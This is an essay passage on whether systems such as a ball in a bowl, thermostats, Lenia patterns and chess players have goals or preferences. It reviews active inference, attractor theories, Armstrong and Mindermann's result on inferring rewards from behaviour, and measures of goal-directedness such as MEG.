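Here *o* is what the system observes, *m* is its model, *s* stands for the hidden states of the world, and *Q* is the distribution that the system's internal states encode. The first term is the surprise, which is larger when the observation is less likely under the model. The second term measures how far *Q* is from the correct distribution given the observation. This term is never negative, so the free energy is never less than the surprise.

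In the window example, the odds that the window is open are even and a report of "cold" has a probability of 0.5, so the surprise is 1 bit. After that report, the correct probability that the window is open is 0.8. If *Q* stays at 0.5, the second term is about 0.32 bits and the free energy is 1.32 bits. Changing *Q* to 0.8 lowers the free energy to 1 bit. A system can also act on the world to make later observations less surprising. An animal that feels hotter than its model predicts may revise its beliefs or move into the shade. In these terms, the thermostat's set point is the temperature it "expects", and it turns on the heater to make the room match.

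Beni and Friston, like Samengo, accept that a cooling drink, in their case a cup of tea, is goal-directed in a basic sense. But they say that we can describe the cooling with thermodynamics alone, without crediting the cup with expectations about the results of its actions. They also warn against reading every feature of these models as a literal feature of the system. The ball in the valley looks like the same kind of case.

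Beni and Friston therefore propose to grade goal-directedness by *temporal depth*, meaning how far a system's model reaches into the past and future. The cup only reduces free energy in the present. A person who adds cold milk to her tea has a model of what would happen if she did and if she didn't. She can also take a small sip first to learn the tea's temperature, though she may burn her tongue slightly if it is too hot. They describe such an agent as minimizing *expected* free energy, which combines how bad she expects an action's outcome to be with how much she expects to learn from it. They say people can have goals in this sense and the weather cannot. They also exclude evolution, because natural selection involves no model of what other mutations would have done.

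This seems to be the right kind of difference, but one way that Beni and Friston put it is less convincing. They call the simple processes Markovian, meaning that their next state depends only on the present one, and say that planning makes an agent's behaviour non-Markovian. Our thermostat shows why this doesn't work as a test. At exactly 20 degrees its heater may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last at 19.5 or at 20.5. If we record only the temperature, the thermostat's behaviour is non-Markovian, although it doesn't plan anything. If we also record the position of the switch, its behaviour becomes Markovian. The same might be true of a person if we could record the whole state of her brain, including her expectations. Whether a process is Markovian depends on what we include in the description, so we need to check directly whether something inside the system predicts the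 results of its actions.

A thermostat that models the room would be easy to build. Suppose a thermostat holds the room at 19.5°C overnight and has to bring it to 20.5°C by seven in the morning. When it is 5°C outside, this takes about 40 minutes, so the heater has to start at 6:20. A plain timer could do that. But when it is −5°C outside, the same heater needs about two hours, and the timer would still start it at 6:20, which is too late. A thermostat that stores how fast the room loses heat and how much the heater adds can calculate that it has to start at five, even if it has never run on such a cold night. Its predictions cover only one room and the next two hours, but it has a world model in the sense we started with.

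### Control is not the same as preference

In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin, Friston and colleagues (2026) try to turn these ideas into a test for agency in AI systems. They think current definitions rely too heavily on autonomy and goal-directedness, and propose three criteria instead. An action must be intentional, meaning it comes from the system's own beliefs and desires. It must be rational, meaning it follows from those beliefs and desires given the system's model of the world. The system must therefore have such a model, though the model may be wrong. Finally, the action must be explainable, meaning an observer can trace it back to the internal states that caused it.

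They illustrate this with a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. One arm has cheese and the other has a shock, with equal chances of either arrangement, and the agent can't leave an arm once it has entered. It can first visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. The agent's beliefs are probabilities over the hidden states of the maze. Its desires are probabilities over observations, with high probabilities for the ones it wants, such as seeing cheese. The agent looks only one step ahead, but it goes to the cue first because that removes 1 bit of uncertainty.

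To measure agency, Wilson and colleagues use *empowerment*, the greatest amount of information that an agent's choice of action could carry about what it will observe next:

Empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *O*),

where *A* is the action, *O* the next observation, *p*(*a*) the probability of each action and *I* the mutual information between the two. At the start, going left and going right offer the same even chance of cheese or a shock, so the agent really has two distinguishable options, and its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. After it visits the cue, its three actions lead to three different observations, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Inside either arm, every action leads to the same observation, so its empowerment is 0.

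The ball would score 0 on empowerment because it has no actions to choose from, while a thermostat whose heater affects its next reading would score up to 1 bit. But empowerment measures a system's capability, not its preferences. The agent wants cheese as much before visiting the cue as afterwards, and it still wants cheese if it ends up trapped with the shock, just as a prisoner in a locked cell still wants to leave.

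The score also depends on how we describe the observations. Wilson and colleagues note that in a standard software version of this maze, which has 24 possible observations, empowerment is already at its maximum at the start, so they built a simpler maze. They add that if we count only the actions the agent would choose, an agent that loves cheese always has an empowerment of 0, because its preferences leave it only one thing to do. A strong preference would then count against agency. The three criteria are more useful for our question than this measure because they concern the beliefs and desires that produced an action rather than how many options were open.

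### Which kinds of model the ball has

The table sorts the meanings of "model" by what they include. The last column is for the thermostat that calculates when to start heating.

| What "having a model" means | Ball in a bowl | Simple thermostat | Predicting thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses depend on the state of the surroundings in a regular way | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some consistent interpretation in terms of beliefs exists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
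| Treating it as rational helps us to predict it | Hardly | A little | Somewhat more |
| A separate internal state tracks the surroundings and can be wrong about them | No | Yes | Yes |
| Something inside predicts the results of actions | No | No | Yes |

On the first two meanings of "model", the claim that a preference requires a model is true but useless, because it rules out neither the ball nor a rock. On Dennett's meaning, having a model is a matter of degree, and the ball ranks very near the bottom. The fourth meaning distinguishes the ball from both thermostats, and we can use a candle to test whether something has a model in this sense.

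Only the last meaning fits our definition of a world model. If preferences require one, the simple thermostat doesn't prefer 20 degrees, although it has a target that we can change and a state that can misrepresent the room. It isn't obvious that we should accept such a demanding condition. A thirsty animal that heads for water by smell alone may predict no more than the strip does, yet most of us would say it wants to drink.

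## A self-maintaining pattern that turns away from danger

Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, studied moving patterns that exist only in Lenia, a computer simulation that Bert Chan introduced in 2019. They found that three out of four tended to turn away from places that could destroy them. Unlike an animal that follows a smell, the patterns have no nose or muscles. Nothing in them represents danger either, so they show how much a system can do with an attractor alone.

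### How the patterns move

Lenia is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at the same time by the same rule. Each cell can have any value from 0 to 1, unlike the cells in John Conway's Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton, which are either on or off. Opposite edges of the grid join up, so a pattern that leaves on the right comes back on the left.

At each step, every cell takes a weighted average *U* of the values around it. The weights depend only on distance, so no direction counts for more than another. A fixed growth function *G* turns this average into an amount to add to the cell's value *A* or subtract from it:

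*A*ₜ₊₁ = clip(*A*ₜ + Δ*t* · *G*(*U*ₜ)),

where Δ*t* is the size of the step and "clip" means that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. With some rules and starting arrangements, the result is a compact blob that glides across the grid and roughly keeps its shape. No cell moves. The blob travels like a wave through a stadium crowd, as cells in front of it light up and cells behind it fade.

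To add regions that gave the patterns no information, Cool and colleagues left the hidden cells out of each neighbourhood average and averaged over the rest. If they had set the hidden cells to 0, those zeros would have been included in the neighbouring cells' averages. Suppose that hidden cells have 40% of the weight in a cell's neighbourhood, and that the visible cells contribute 0.12 to the average. Dividing by the remaining 60% gives 0.12/0.6 = 0.2, whereas ordinary empty space would have kept the average at 0.12. The cell therefore grows or shrinks differently near a hidden region, which can deform or destroy the pattern.

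The researchers placed each of four patterns from Chan's catalogue in the centre of ten environments with different arrangements of hidden regions. In each environment, they ran each pattern from 360 starting directions for up to 2,000 steps, making 14,400 runs in total.

They also had to define what counted as the same pattern, since its cells fluctuate slightly even when nothing disturbs it. They listed the values of its active cells from highest to lowest and measured the distance between this list and a typical one as the average gap between their values. For example, the distance between the lists 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 is (0.1 + 0 + 0.2)/3 = 0.1. A pattern had recovered if its distance from the typical list, averaged over five steps, returned to the range they had measured in undisturbed patterns. It was dead if its total mass fell below 0.01. The remaining patterns either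 exploded across the grid or turned into something else. This method doesn't account for where the cells are, so a scrambled pattern could in principle count as recovered, but Cool and colleagues report that it reliably separated the outcomes they cared about.

The best survivor was the Orbium (labelled O2u). It travels in a straight line until a hidden region comes within range of its cells' averages. If the region is ahead and to the right, the Orbium starts turning left, and it turns more sharply as it gets closer. The turn begins before the pattern's body reaches the region, because the averages take in cells some distance beyond the body. Two other patterns, K4s and K6s, also tended to avoid hidden regions, but the fourth, S1s, usually died when it met one. Cool and colleagues call the avoidance *agnosiophobia*, or fear of the unknown, although nobody designed or evolved the patterns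 to do it.

### Why a disturbance turns them

The pattern's form is an attractor, so the cells settle back into the same shape after a small enough disturbance. But the attractor contains that shape at every position on the grid and facing in every direction. Since the rule treats all directions alike, nothing restores the old heading once it has changed. Cool and colleagues call heading a *free variable*.

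A ball can have one too. If we knock a ball up the side of a ring-shaped gutter, it rolls back to the bottom but may come to rest further round the ring.

A free variable makes a turn possible, but something also has to link the disturbance to the turn. A small model of our own shows how this could work. Let *x* be the pattern's distortion, positive if the disturbance is on the right and negative if it is on the left, and let θ be its heading, measured in degrees to the left. Suppose that

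d*x*/d*t* = −*kx* and dθ/d*t* = *cx*.

A distortion that starts at *p* fades as *pe*⁻ᵏᵗ, and the pattern turns a total of *cp*/*k* degrees as it recovers. With *p* = 1, *c* = 30 and *k* = 1, it turns 30° to the left. If it recovers four times more slowly (*k* = 0.25), it turns 120°. If *c* is 0, it regains its shape without turning, however long the recovery takes.

The real patterns also don't recover if they are pushed past the edge of their basin of attraction. To find each pattern's vulnerable spots, Cool and colleagues placed a permanent hidden patch, three cells by three, on every part of its body in turn. A patch on one side generally turned the pattern toward the other side.

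| Pattern | What it does near hidden regions | What small patches on its body do |
|---|---|---|
| Orbium (O2u) | Turns away, most effectively when it approaches at an angle | Kill it at the centre of its front edge and in its core; just ahead of there, turn it, sometimes by nearly 180° |
| K4s | Follows the edge, then heads off in a new direction; sometimes collapses into a pulsing shape and comes out facing the other way | Kill it in a few places, which lie behind others that turn it sharply |
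| K6s | Often travels along the edge | Never kill it, though some on its midline make it explode or change form; turn it only weakly |
| S1s | Usually dies | Kill it along most of its front |

The places where a patch caused a large turn were next to the places where a patch killed the pattern or it did not recover. The pattern also turned sharply only when it recovered slowly and became badly distorted on the way, although many such recoveries hardly changed its heading. Cool and colleagues conclude that the patterns turn sharply when a disturbance takes them close to the edge of the basin without pushing them out. Similarly, the ball on the hill with two valleys moved more slowly when it started nearer the rim.

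S1s can also face in any direction, so it doesn't fail for lack of a free variable. Its disturbances are only weakly linked to turning, and the places where a disturbance is fatal are at its front, so a hidden region tends to kill it before it can turn. The Orbium touches the same region with parts that make it turn, which gives it time to get away before the region reaches its core.

Turning *away* from a hidden region is separate from regaining shape, and Cool and colleagues say that the patterns could have behaved differently. In our small model, making *c* negative is enough to turn the pattern towards the disturbance. It still regains its shape as before, until it moves into a region that kills it. The researchers can't yet predict from a rule alone whether its patterns will turn away, and they tested only four patterns and one kind of disturbance.

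### Goals far from equilibrium

If the pattern's form is an attractor, so that the pattern returns to it after a disturbance, one could say that the pattern's goal is to keep this form. Heylighen (2022) defends a theory of this kind in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*. He interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor and argues that this interpretation explains several features that earlier writers used to recognize goal-directed behaviour.

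One of these is *equifinality*, which means that different starting states lead to the same end. The others include persistence, which means recovery from disturbances, and plasticity, which McShea also uses and which is similar to equifinality. All three follow from having a basin of attraction. A goal can also be a range of states. For example, human body temperature has to stay between about 35 and 40°C, according to the Principia Cybernetica Web.

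A ball in a bowl also has all three features, so Heylighen needs the words "far from equilibrium" to exclude it. A system is at thermodynamic equilibrium when it has settled into a state that it needs no supply of energy to maintain. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) contrasts a goal with the resting place of a ball at the bottom of a pit, and says that the active intervention Heylighen requires for a goal needs a continuing supply of energy. A person's body stays at about 37°C in a cold room only because it keeps burning food, and if the person died, it would cool to the temperature of the room.

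They also compare a leaf in the wind with a sailing boat. The leaf goes wherever the wind blows it, while the boat can use the wind's energy to zigzag against the wind.

Busseniers and colleagues want to explain how goals could arise before there were designers or brains. They look for networks of chemical reactions that can replace everything they use up. Suppose two molecules of *a* combine to make one of *b*, and each *b* turns back into one *a*. The network produces both chemicals, but eight molecules of *a* make four of *b*, which turn back into only four of *a*, and the amount keeps halving until a single *a* is left. If each *b* turned into two molecules of *a* instead, the network could keep going. Busseniers and colleagues consider persisting in this way the simplest goal a system can have, although they say some systems have goals that are independent of their survival or even go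 against it.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) makes a related distinction between machines and living things, based on where their goals come from. A designer usually chooses a machine's goal in advance, whereas an organism's most basic goal, to remain a viable whole, comes from its own organization. This helps to separate an animal from a thermostat, whose setting doesn't affect whether it survives.

Using energy doesn't seem to be enough for a goal, though. A liquid heated from below can form convection cells, regular circular flows that last only as long as the heat does. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, from Heylighen's research group, denies that these are effectively goal-directed, because a slightly smaller temperature difference may destroy them. The group also requires resilience, the ability to recover from a wide range of disturbances. But a fountain uses energy constantly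 too, and its jet re-forms whenever someone passes a hand through it. CLEA could answer that the fountain doesn't produce its own pump or water. That is a good reason to treat a fountain differently from an organism, but it doesn't have much to do with energy.

### A scale that includes the ball

Cool and colleagues accept much of Heylighen's theory but object to the energy condition because it would exclude their patterns. A Lenia pattern keeps its form through many disturbances, but nothing in Lenia corresponds to energy, so it makes no sense to ask whether the pattern is far from thermodynamic equilibrium. They worry that the condition would also exclude other systems whose relationship to energy is absent or hard to recognize, however rich their behaviour.

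I think the objection succeeds, even though the computer uses electricity. The electricity runs the program for the whole grid, not for the pattern in particular. The computer would use about as much to update an empty grid, and it would also use electricity to simulate a ball in a bowl.

Cool and colleagues suggest placing the ball in a bowl, Lenia patterns and living things on a continuum rather than drawing a dividing line between them. Each one's position would depend on features such as how many free variables its attractor has, how disturbances affect them, and what happens near the edge of the basin. They leave open whether the geometry of basins is enough for a general measure of goal-directedness.

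Such a measure would have to exclude the wrong kind of complexity. A mountain range with a thousand hollows has a more complicated set of basins than a bowl, but a ball on it still only follows the slope. Counting free variables would have a similar problem, since the ball in the gutter has one. We could carve slanting grooves into the side of the gutter so that a ball knocked upwards always rolled back a little further round. The ball would then have a free variable and a link from disturbances to that variable, like the Orbium, but few people would think it had a goal.

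### Albantakis's animats

In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) doubts that behaviour can show that a system has goals of its own, however well it fits those goals. Her animats are simulated creatures in a world 16 units by 36, where blocks fall one at a time while drifting left or right. An animat can also move left or right, and it scores by catching blocks of size 1 and avoiding blocks of size 3. Its brain is a network of on-off elements, with at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them.

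The brains began with no connections. In 50 experiments of 60,000 generations each, random mutations changed the brains and the program selected the animats with better scores. Thirteen experiments ended with animats that never made a mistake. An observer would naturally say that one of these animats was trying to catch the small blocks, and this description predicts every success. But the goal comes from the experimenter's scoring rule, and Albantakis asks whether it also corresponds to anything inside the animat.

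She compared two perfect brains. In one, signals run only forwards, from the sensors through the hidden elements to the motors. In the other, the hidden elements also affect each other. She used Φ, a measure from integrated information theory of how much a system's parts constrain one another as a whole. Φ is roughly the least information that would be lost by cutting the system into parts. It is zero for the forward-only brain, because at least one part is always unaffected by the rest. In the other brain, the two hidden elements together have a Φ above zero.

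Both animats perform equally well, but Albantakis concludes that only the second brain contains a unit that is causally separate from its surroundings. The first is a cascade of switches, and any line we draw around it is arbitrary. She thinks even the second is far from having goals of its own, since it has at most three mechanisms for making distinctions. Six of the 13 perfect strains had connections that ran back as well as forwards, so this simple task didn't favour either kind of brain. A harder task that needed more memory did favour integrated brains.

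Her argument depends on integrated information theory, and we don't have to accept that a preference requires a positive Φ. If two brains would do the same thing in every possible situation, a ranking that guides behaviour would guide both equally well. The theory also doesn't clearly exclude Lenia patterns, because their cells affect each other. The empty cells around a pattern affect it too, so someone would have to calculate whether the pattern's visible edge is also the edge of a causal unit.

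A more modest version of her point doesn't need the theory. Suppose the experimenter reverses the scoring, so that animats score by catching large blocks. An animat that is already alive will go on catching small ones, because the score affects which animats reproduce, not how any of them behaves. So the scoring rule explains how the animat came to behave this way, but the animat doesn't use it as a goal. Likewise, avoiding hidden regions helps a Lenia pattern survive, but this benefit doesn't cause the pattern to turn.

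### Does the Orbium prefer to survive?

The Orbium does more than the ball to stay in its basin. A ball in a hollow rolls back after a push, but its movement never makes the next push less likely. Turning often lets the Orbium escape disturbances that would have killed it. The Orbium also keeps its form and its way of turning wherever it goes on the grid, whereas a ball carried to another hill leaves its resting place behind. This makes it easier to locate the tendency in the pattern, although the pattern still depends on the rule that runs on every cell.

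So "avoids" is a fair description of what the Orbium does, and more informative than it would be for a ball that rolls around a rock. But I don't think the word describes a preference. The Orbium doesn't rank the directions it could take, and its ability to turn depends on its form holding up equally well in any direction. It also has nothing like a thermostat's dial, so to make it turn towards hidden regions, we would have to find a different pattern or a different rule.

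A trap would show how little the Orbium's survival affects where it turns. Suppose we put a small hidden patch on its right, which makes it turn sharply left, and a large hidden region to the left, beyond the reach of its cells' averages. The Orbium will turn towards the large region, because nothing that far away can affect the turn. An animal that could see both and wanted to live would put up with the small patch. The ball on the hill with two valleys had the same limitation, since deepening the far valley made no difference to where the ball rolled.

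A further difficulty is that S1s, the pattern that dies, might dislike hidden regions as much as the Orbium does but be bad at turning. If a thermostat's heater were too weak, we could still read its target temperature from the dial. S1s has no dial, and its behaviour is no better evidence that it is trying to avoid hidden regions and failing than that it isn't trying at all.

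## A losing chess player: when behaviour does not fix a preference

As with S1s, a person's behaviour may not settle what she prefers. A chess player who loses may want to win but play badly, or she may want to lose and be skilled at doing so. An uncle who lets his niece win has to see which moves are good in order to avoid them, but a beginner might make the same moves by mistake.

A chess program's behaviour can also fit more than one goal. In the discussion of his post *humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considers a program that tends to hold on to its bishops. Its goal might be to keep them, or it might be to win, but a programming error makes it overvalue them.

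### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a formal version of this difficulty. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a *reward function* *R* and a *planner* *p*. Her reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, higher for what she wants more. Her planner turns a reward function into a *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation, and contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π, where π is the policy she follows.

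Suppose a player has only two legal moves. One wins the game at once and the other loses it, and she plays the losing move.

| Planner | Reward function | Resulting move |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: takes the highest reward | Winning +1, losing −1 | Winning |
| Perfect | Winning −1, losing +1 | Losing |
| Perverse: takes the lowest reward | Winning +1, losing −1 | Losing |
| Perverse | Winning −1, losing +1 | Winning |
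| Fixed: plays the losing move whatever the reward | Any, including 0 for everything | Losing |

Her move rules out two of these pairs, but the remaining ones include both reward functions, so we still don't know whether she wants to win.

Watching more games doesn't solve the problem. Suppose she always finds checkmates in one move and always misses checkmates in two. We would normally say that she wants to win but can't see far ahead. But a perfect planner would play the same way if its reward function gave 1 to every move she makes and 0 to every other move. On this description, she plays flawlessly and likes quick checkmates but dislikes slow ones. A perverse planner, which always chooses the move with the lowest reward, would also play the same way if its reward function gave −1 to every move she makes and 0 to the rest.

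Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching her for longer would add nothing. Even then, every reward function is compatible with her behaviour, because for any *R* we can choose a planner that ignores *R* and produces her policy π.

### Why the simplest pair is not the intended one

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function.

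An example with invented numbers shows why this doesn't help. Suppose the shortest program for the player's policy takes 1,000,000 bits, and running a planner on a reward function takes 100 bits of code. Every compatible pair then takes at least 999,900 bits, because adding the 100 bits to a shorter pair would give a program for her policy of under 1,000,000 bits. Now suppose 200 extra bits are enough to turn the program for her policy into a planner that ignores its reward function, and to set every reward to 0. This pair takes 1,000,200 bits, at most 300 more than the simplest pair. The pair that combines a perfect planner with a reward for doing whatever she does is about as short, and so is its perverse counterpart.

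The pair we would consider reasonable also has to separate what she wanted from where she went wrong, and her policy doesn't contain that information. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that including it takes many more bits. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. A reasonable pair would have to include how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. They present this part as a conjecture, and some readers have found the arguments for it weak.

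Their argument about reversed rewards doesn't depend on that conjecture. If the pair (*p*, *R*) fits someone's behaviour, so does (−*p*, −*R*), where −*p* is a planner that reverses the sign of any reward function before using it. The two minus signs cancel, and they take only a few bits to write. So even if the reasonable pair were very simple, a pair with the opposite preferences would be almost as simple. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the reasonable pair is a single digit.

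Armstrong says in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a later version of his post, that we can't infer anything about people's rewards without assumptions about their rationality. One reader replied that some obvious assumptions would do. That morning he had picked up a knife in his kitchen and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which seemed enough to reject the idea that he does the opposite of what he wants. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject. But he said that very many would remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and that nobody had spelled out the necessary assumptions in enough detail.

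One possible assumption is that people learn to choose what they like. A reader of the earlier post imagined a small child choosing between a cupcake and a cricket. The child eats the cricket the first time and cries, but by the fiftieth time reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. On this assumption, the change shows that the child prefers cupcakes. Similarly, if a chess player loses less often the more she practises, she probably wanted to win all along. This still isn't proof, because a perverse learner who gets better at avoiding what she wants would change in the same way, but most of us would accept the assumption.

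### What the ball might want

We can divide the ball's behaviour in the same way if we treat the direction it rolls as its action. On the hill with two valleys, a ball released at −0.50 rolls left into the shallower one. Here are four descriptions that fit this and every other release:

- It wants to be on low ground, and looks only one step ahead.
- It wants to be on high ground, and always takes the worst step.
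- It wants to be in the deeper valley, but the only way it knows to get there is to keep rolling downhill.
- It wants nothing, and rolls downhill anyway.

On the third description, a ball in the shallower valley is like a chess player who wants to win but loses. The ball's behaviour can't rule this description out. But the player might tell us what she was trying to do, or look dismayed when she sees the checkmate she missed, and our assumptions about people help us interpret what she says and does. We have no such evidence about the ball, and it doesn't learn from practice.

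The last description is enough to predict everything the ball does. One reader similarly argued that a pen whose tip retracts when someone presses a button has no values, because the framework doesn't apply to it. When Armstrong asked what would make the framework applicable, the reader suggested that it applies to a system that predicts the consequences of its actions and tries to pick the one with the highest reward, as a chess computer does. This test would exclude both the pen and the ball, but to apply it we have to know how a system works, not only what it does.

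### Is a preference a stance or a fact?

Armstrong goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He argues that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation, or stance, that we choose for some purpose, and never a fact about the world. It feels like a fact because people instinctively take much the same stance towards one another. We take Dennett's intentional stance to predict behaviour, and Armstrong's preference stance to find out what people want so that someone can satisfy those wants. He thinks a superintelligent AI could predict human behaviour perfectly and still conclude that people are fully rational and wanted even their mistakes, and that this AI "would not be wrong".

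A reader objected that they prefer a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denied this would be factually wrong. They compared preferences to temperature. We can invent a scale that gives hotter things smaller numbers, and it may be as simple as the usual one, but a stove is hotter than an ice cube whichever scale we use. Similarly, several reward functions might describe a person without making it arbitrary which life she prefers. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer still wouldn't say that we had any specific preferences. He thought it was enough that we have them in a subjective sense, which we can partly define by empathy and reflection.

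The reader seems right about agony. The theorem is about what we can infer from behaviour, and how a life feels to the person living it is a further fact. An appendix to Armstrong's paper with Mindermann describes a case in which looking inside someone helps, although Armstrong had claimed that once we know someone's policy, observing her can't teach us anything more.

Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only four tens can beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls, so the player with the better hand will take the money. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a lot, and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. Both explanations fit her call, even though their reward functions are exact opposites.

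If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, we could infer what she wants from this only if the variables mean what their names suggest. Finding the equivalent parts in a human brain would be harder still. But the ball has no part that stores an estimate or a goal, so even a complete description of its insides would give us no reason to choose one reward function over another.

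In another online discussion about whether rocks have preferences, a participant suggested a different way to distinguish rocks from people. To extract preferences from any system, we would have to start with a rough interpretation and improve it. With a rock, the final interpretation would depend on where we started. But the structure of a human being might be a "strong attractor" for interpretations, so that we would reach nearly the same one from many starting points.

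Suppose we assume that the chess player wants to lose. We would probably change our minds if we discovered that she pays for lessons, studies her lost games and complains about her mistakes. But if we assume that the ball loves heights and always takes the wrong step, nothing we learn about it will give us a reason to change our minds.

The idea is attractive, but nobody in that discussion said how the improvement would work. A better fit to behaviour can't be the only aim, because a reversed reward function fits the lessons and complaints too. A method that converged would need its own assumptions about how people's wants relate to what they do and say, and those assumptions would have to settle the answer for people but not for rocks.

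### Agents and devices

Some researchers try to measure how useful it is to describe a system by its goals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A *device* description gives the system's output for each input, whereas an *agent* description gives a goal and predicts that the system will usually act in the best way to reach it. They start with even odds and use Bayes' rule to update them:

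*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d).

Here *M*_g is the probability that the agent descriptions together gave to the observed behaviour, and *M*_d is the same for the device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues think a falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as an agent, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go, is much easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its huge list of numerical weights, even though it only reacts to the current position and doesn't search ahead.

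The test case was a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depended only on the last move and what was directly in front of the triangle. These two inputs have 4 × 6 = 24 combinations, and a rule can assign any of four moves to each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible fixed rules. The agent descriptions had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. In the table, a lower score means the description predicted the path better.

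| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, but only slightly |

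These scores are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so a difference of 6.85 for the straight path means odds of *e*^6.85, or about 940 to 1, in favour of an agent. The slow journey to a balloon gave even stronger evidence, because the balloon was hard to reach and the triangle would have been unlikely to get there by following a simple rule. The test can therefore detect an incompetent agent. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The agent description scored much better than the device description (30.3 against 64.5) when Orseau and colleagues allowed goals to change, but much worse (92.1) when they didn't.

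On the hill with two valleys, the ball counts as a device because, as with Dennett's stance, a goal predicts its path from every release point only if it repeats the rule "roll downhill". In a plain bowl, "reach the bottom" predicts the path as well as that rule does, so the ball is a borderline case like the thermostat.

The answer also depends on which goals and rules we include. We could say that the triangle turning at walls wanted to avoid them, but avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call their result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

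### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it is pursuing a particular utility function than by guessing at random. Since a system may pursue a goal badly, they consider every level of success it could have. For each level, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it, and they use whichever of these predicts the real behaviour best. For a single decision *D* with *n* options,

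MEG = max over *q* of E[log *q*(*D*) − log(1/*n*)],

where *q* is one of these predictions and E is the average over what the system actually does.

In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right with equal probability, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction assigns the move towards the cheese a probability of 80%, so the average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

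A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues say this makes sense because the score measures how unlikely it is that the result was an accident, though they add that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. In our two-move position, a player who always loses would therefore score as high as one who always wins. Her score would show that her losses depend on her choices in a regular way, but not whether she wants to lose or has a perverse planner.

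MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure in a small grid with a goal in one corner, a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards the cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score for the intended goal fell from 2.4 to nearly 0.

In a second experiment the agent always acted optimally, but the goal grew from one square to four. The score fell from 37.8 with one square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. An easier goal generally gives weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it, since many ways of behaving would reach it. When a neural network instead searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it still looked strongly directed towards those.

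To apply MEG to the ball, we have to pretend that it chooses between left and right. Suppose we release it equally often at −0.50, where it rolls left, and at 0.50, where it rolls right. If its goal were to reach the deeper valley, it should go right from both places. It does so only half the time, so assuming this goal lets us predict its direction no better than guessing, and the score is 0. If its goal is to be lower after the next step, we can predict its direction every time, and the score is 0.69. But MacDermott and colleagues warn that any system without randomness can get the maximum score for a goal about its own actions, and a goal about only the next step is close to being a goal about actions. If we admit that the ball has only one option at each place, the maximum score is log 1 = 0.

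Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In one example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Moving at random then looks the same as pursuing the black hole. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that what counts as affecting a goal depends on how we set up the model. A ball in a bowl is a similar case. Its MEG for reaching the bottom falls as the attractor becomes more reliable. If the ball reaches the bottom whichever way it first rolls, MEG is 0, because its direction makes no difference to where it ends up.

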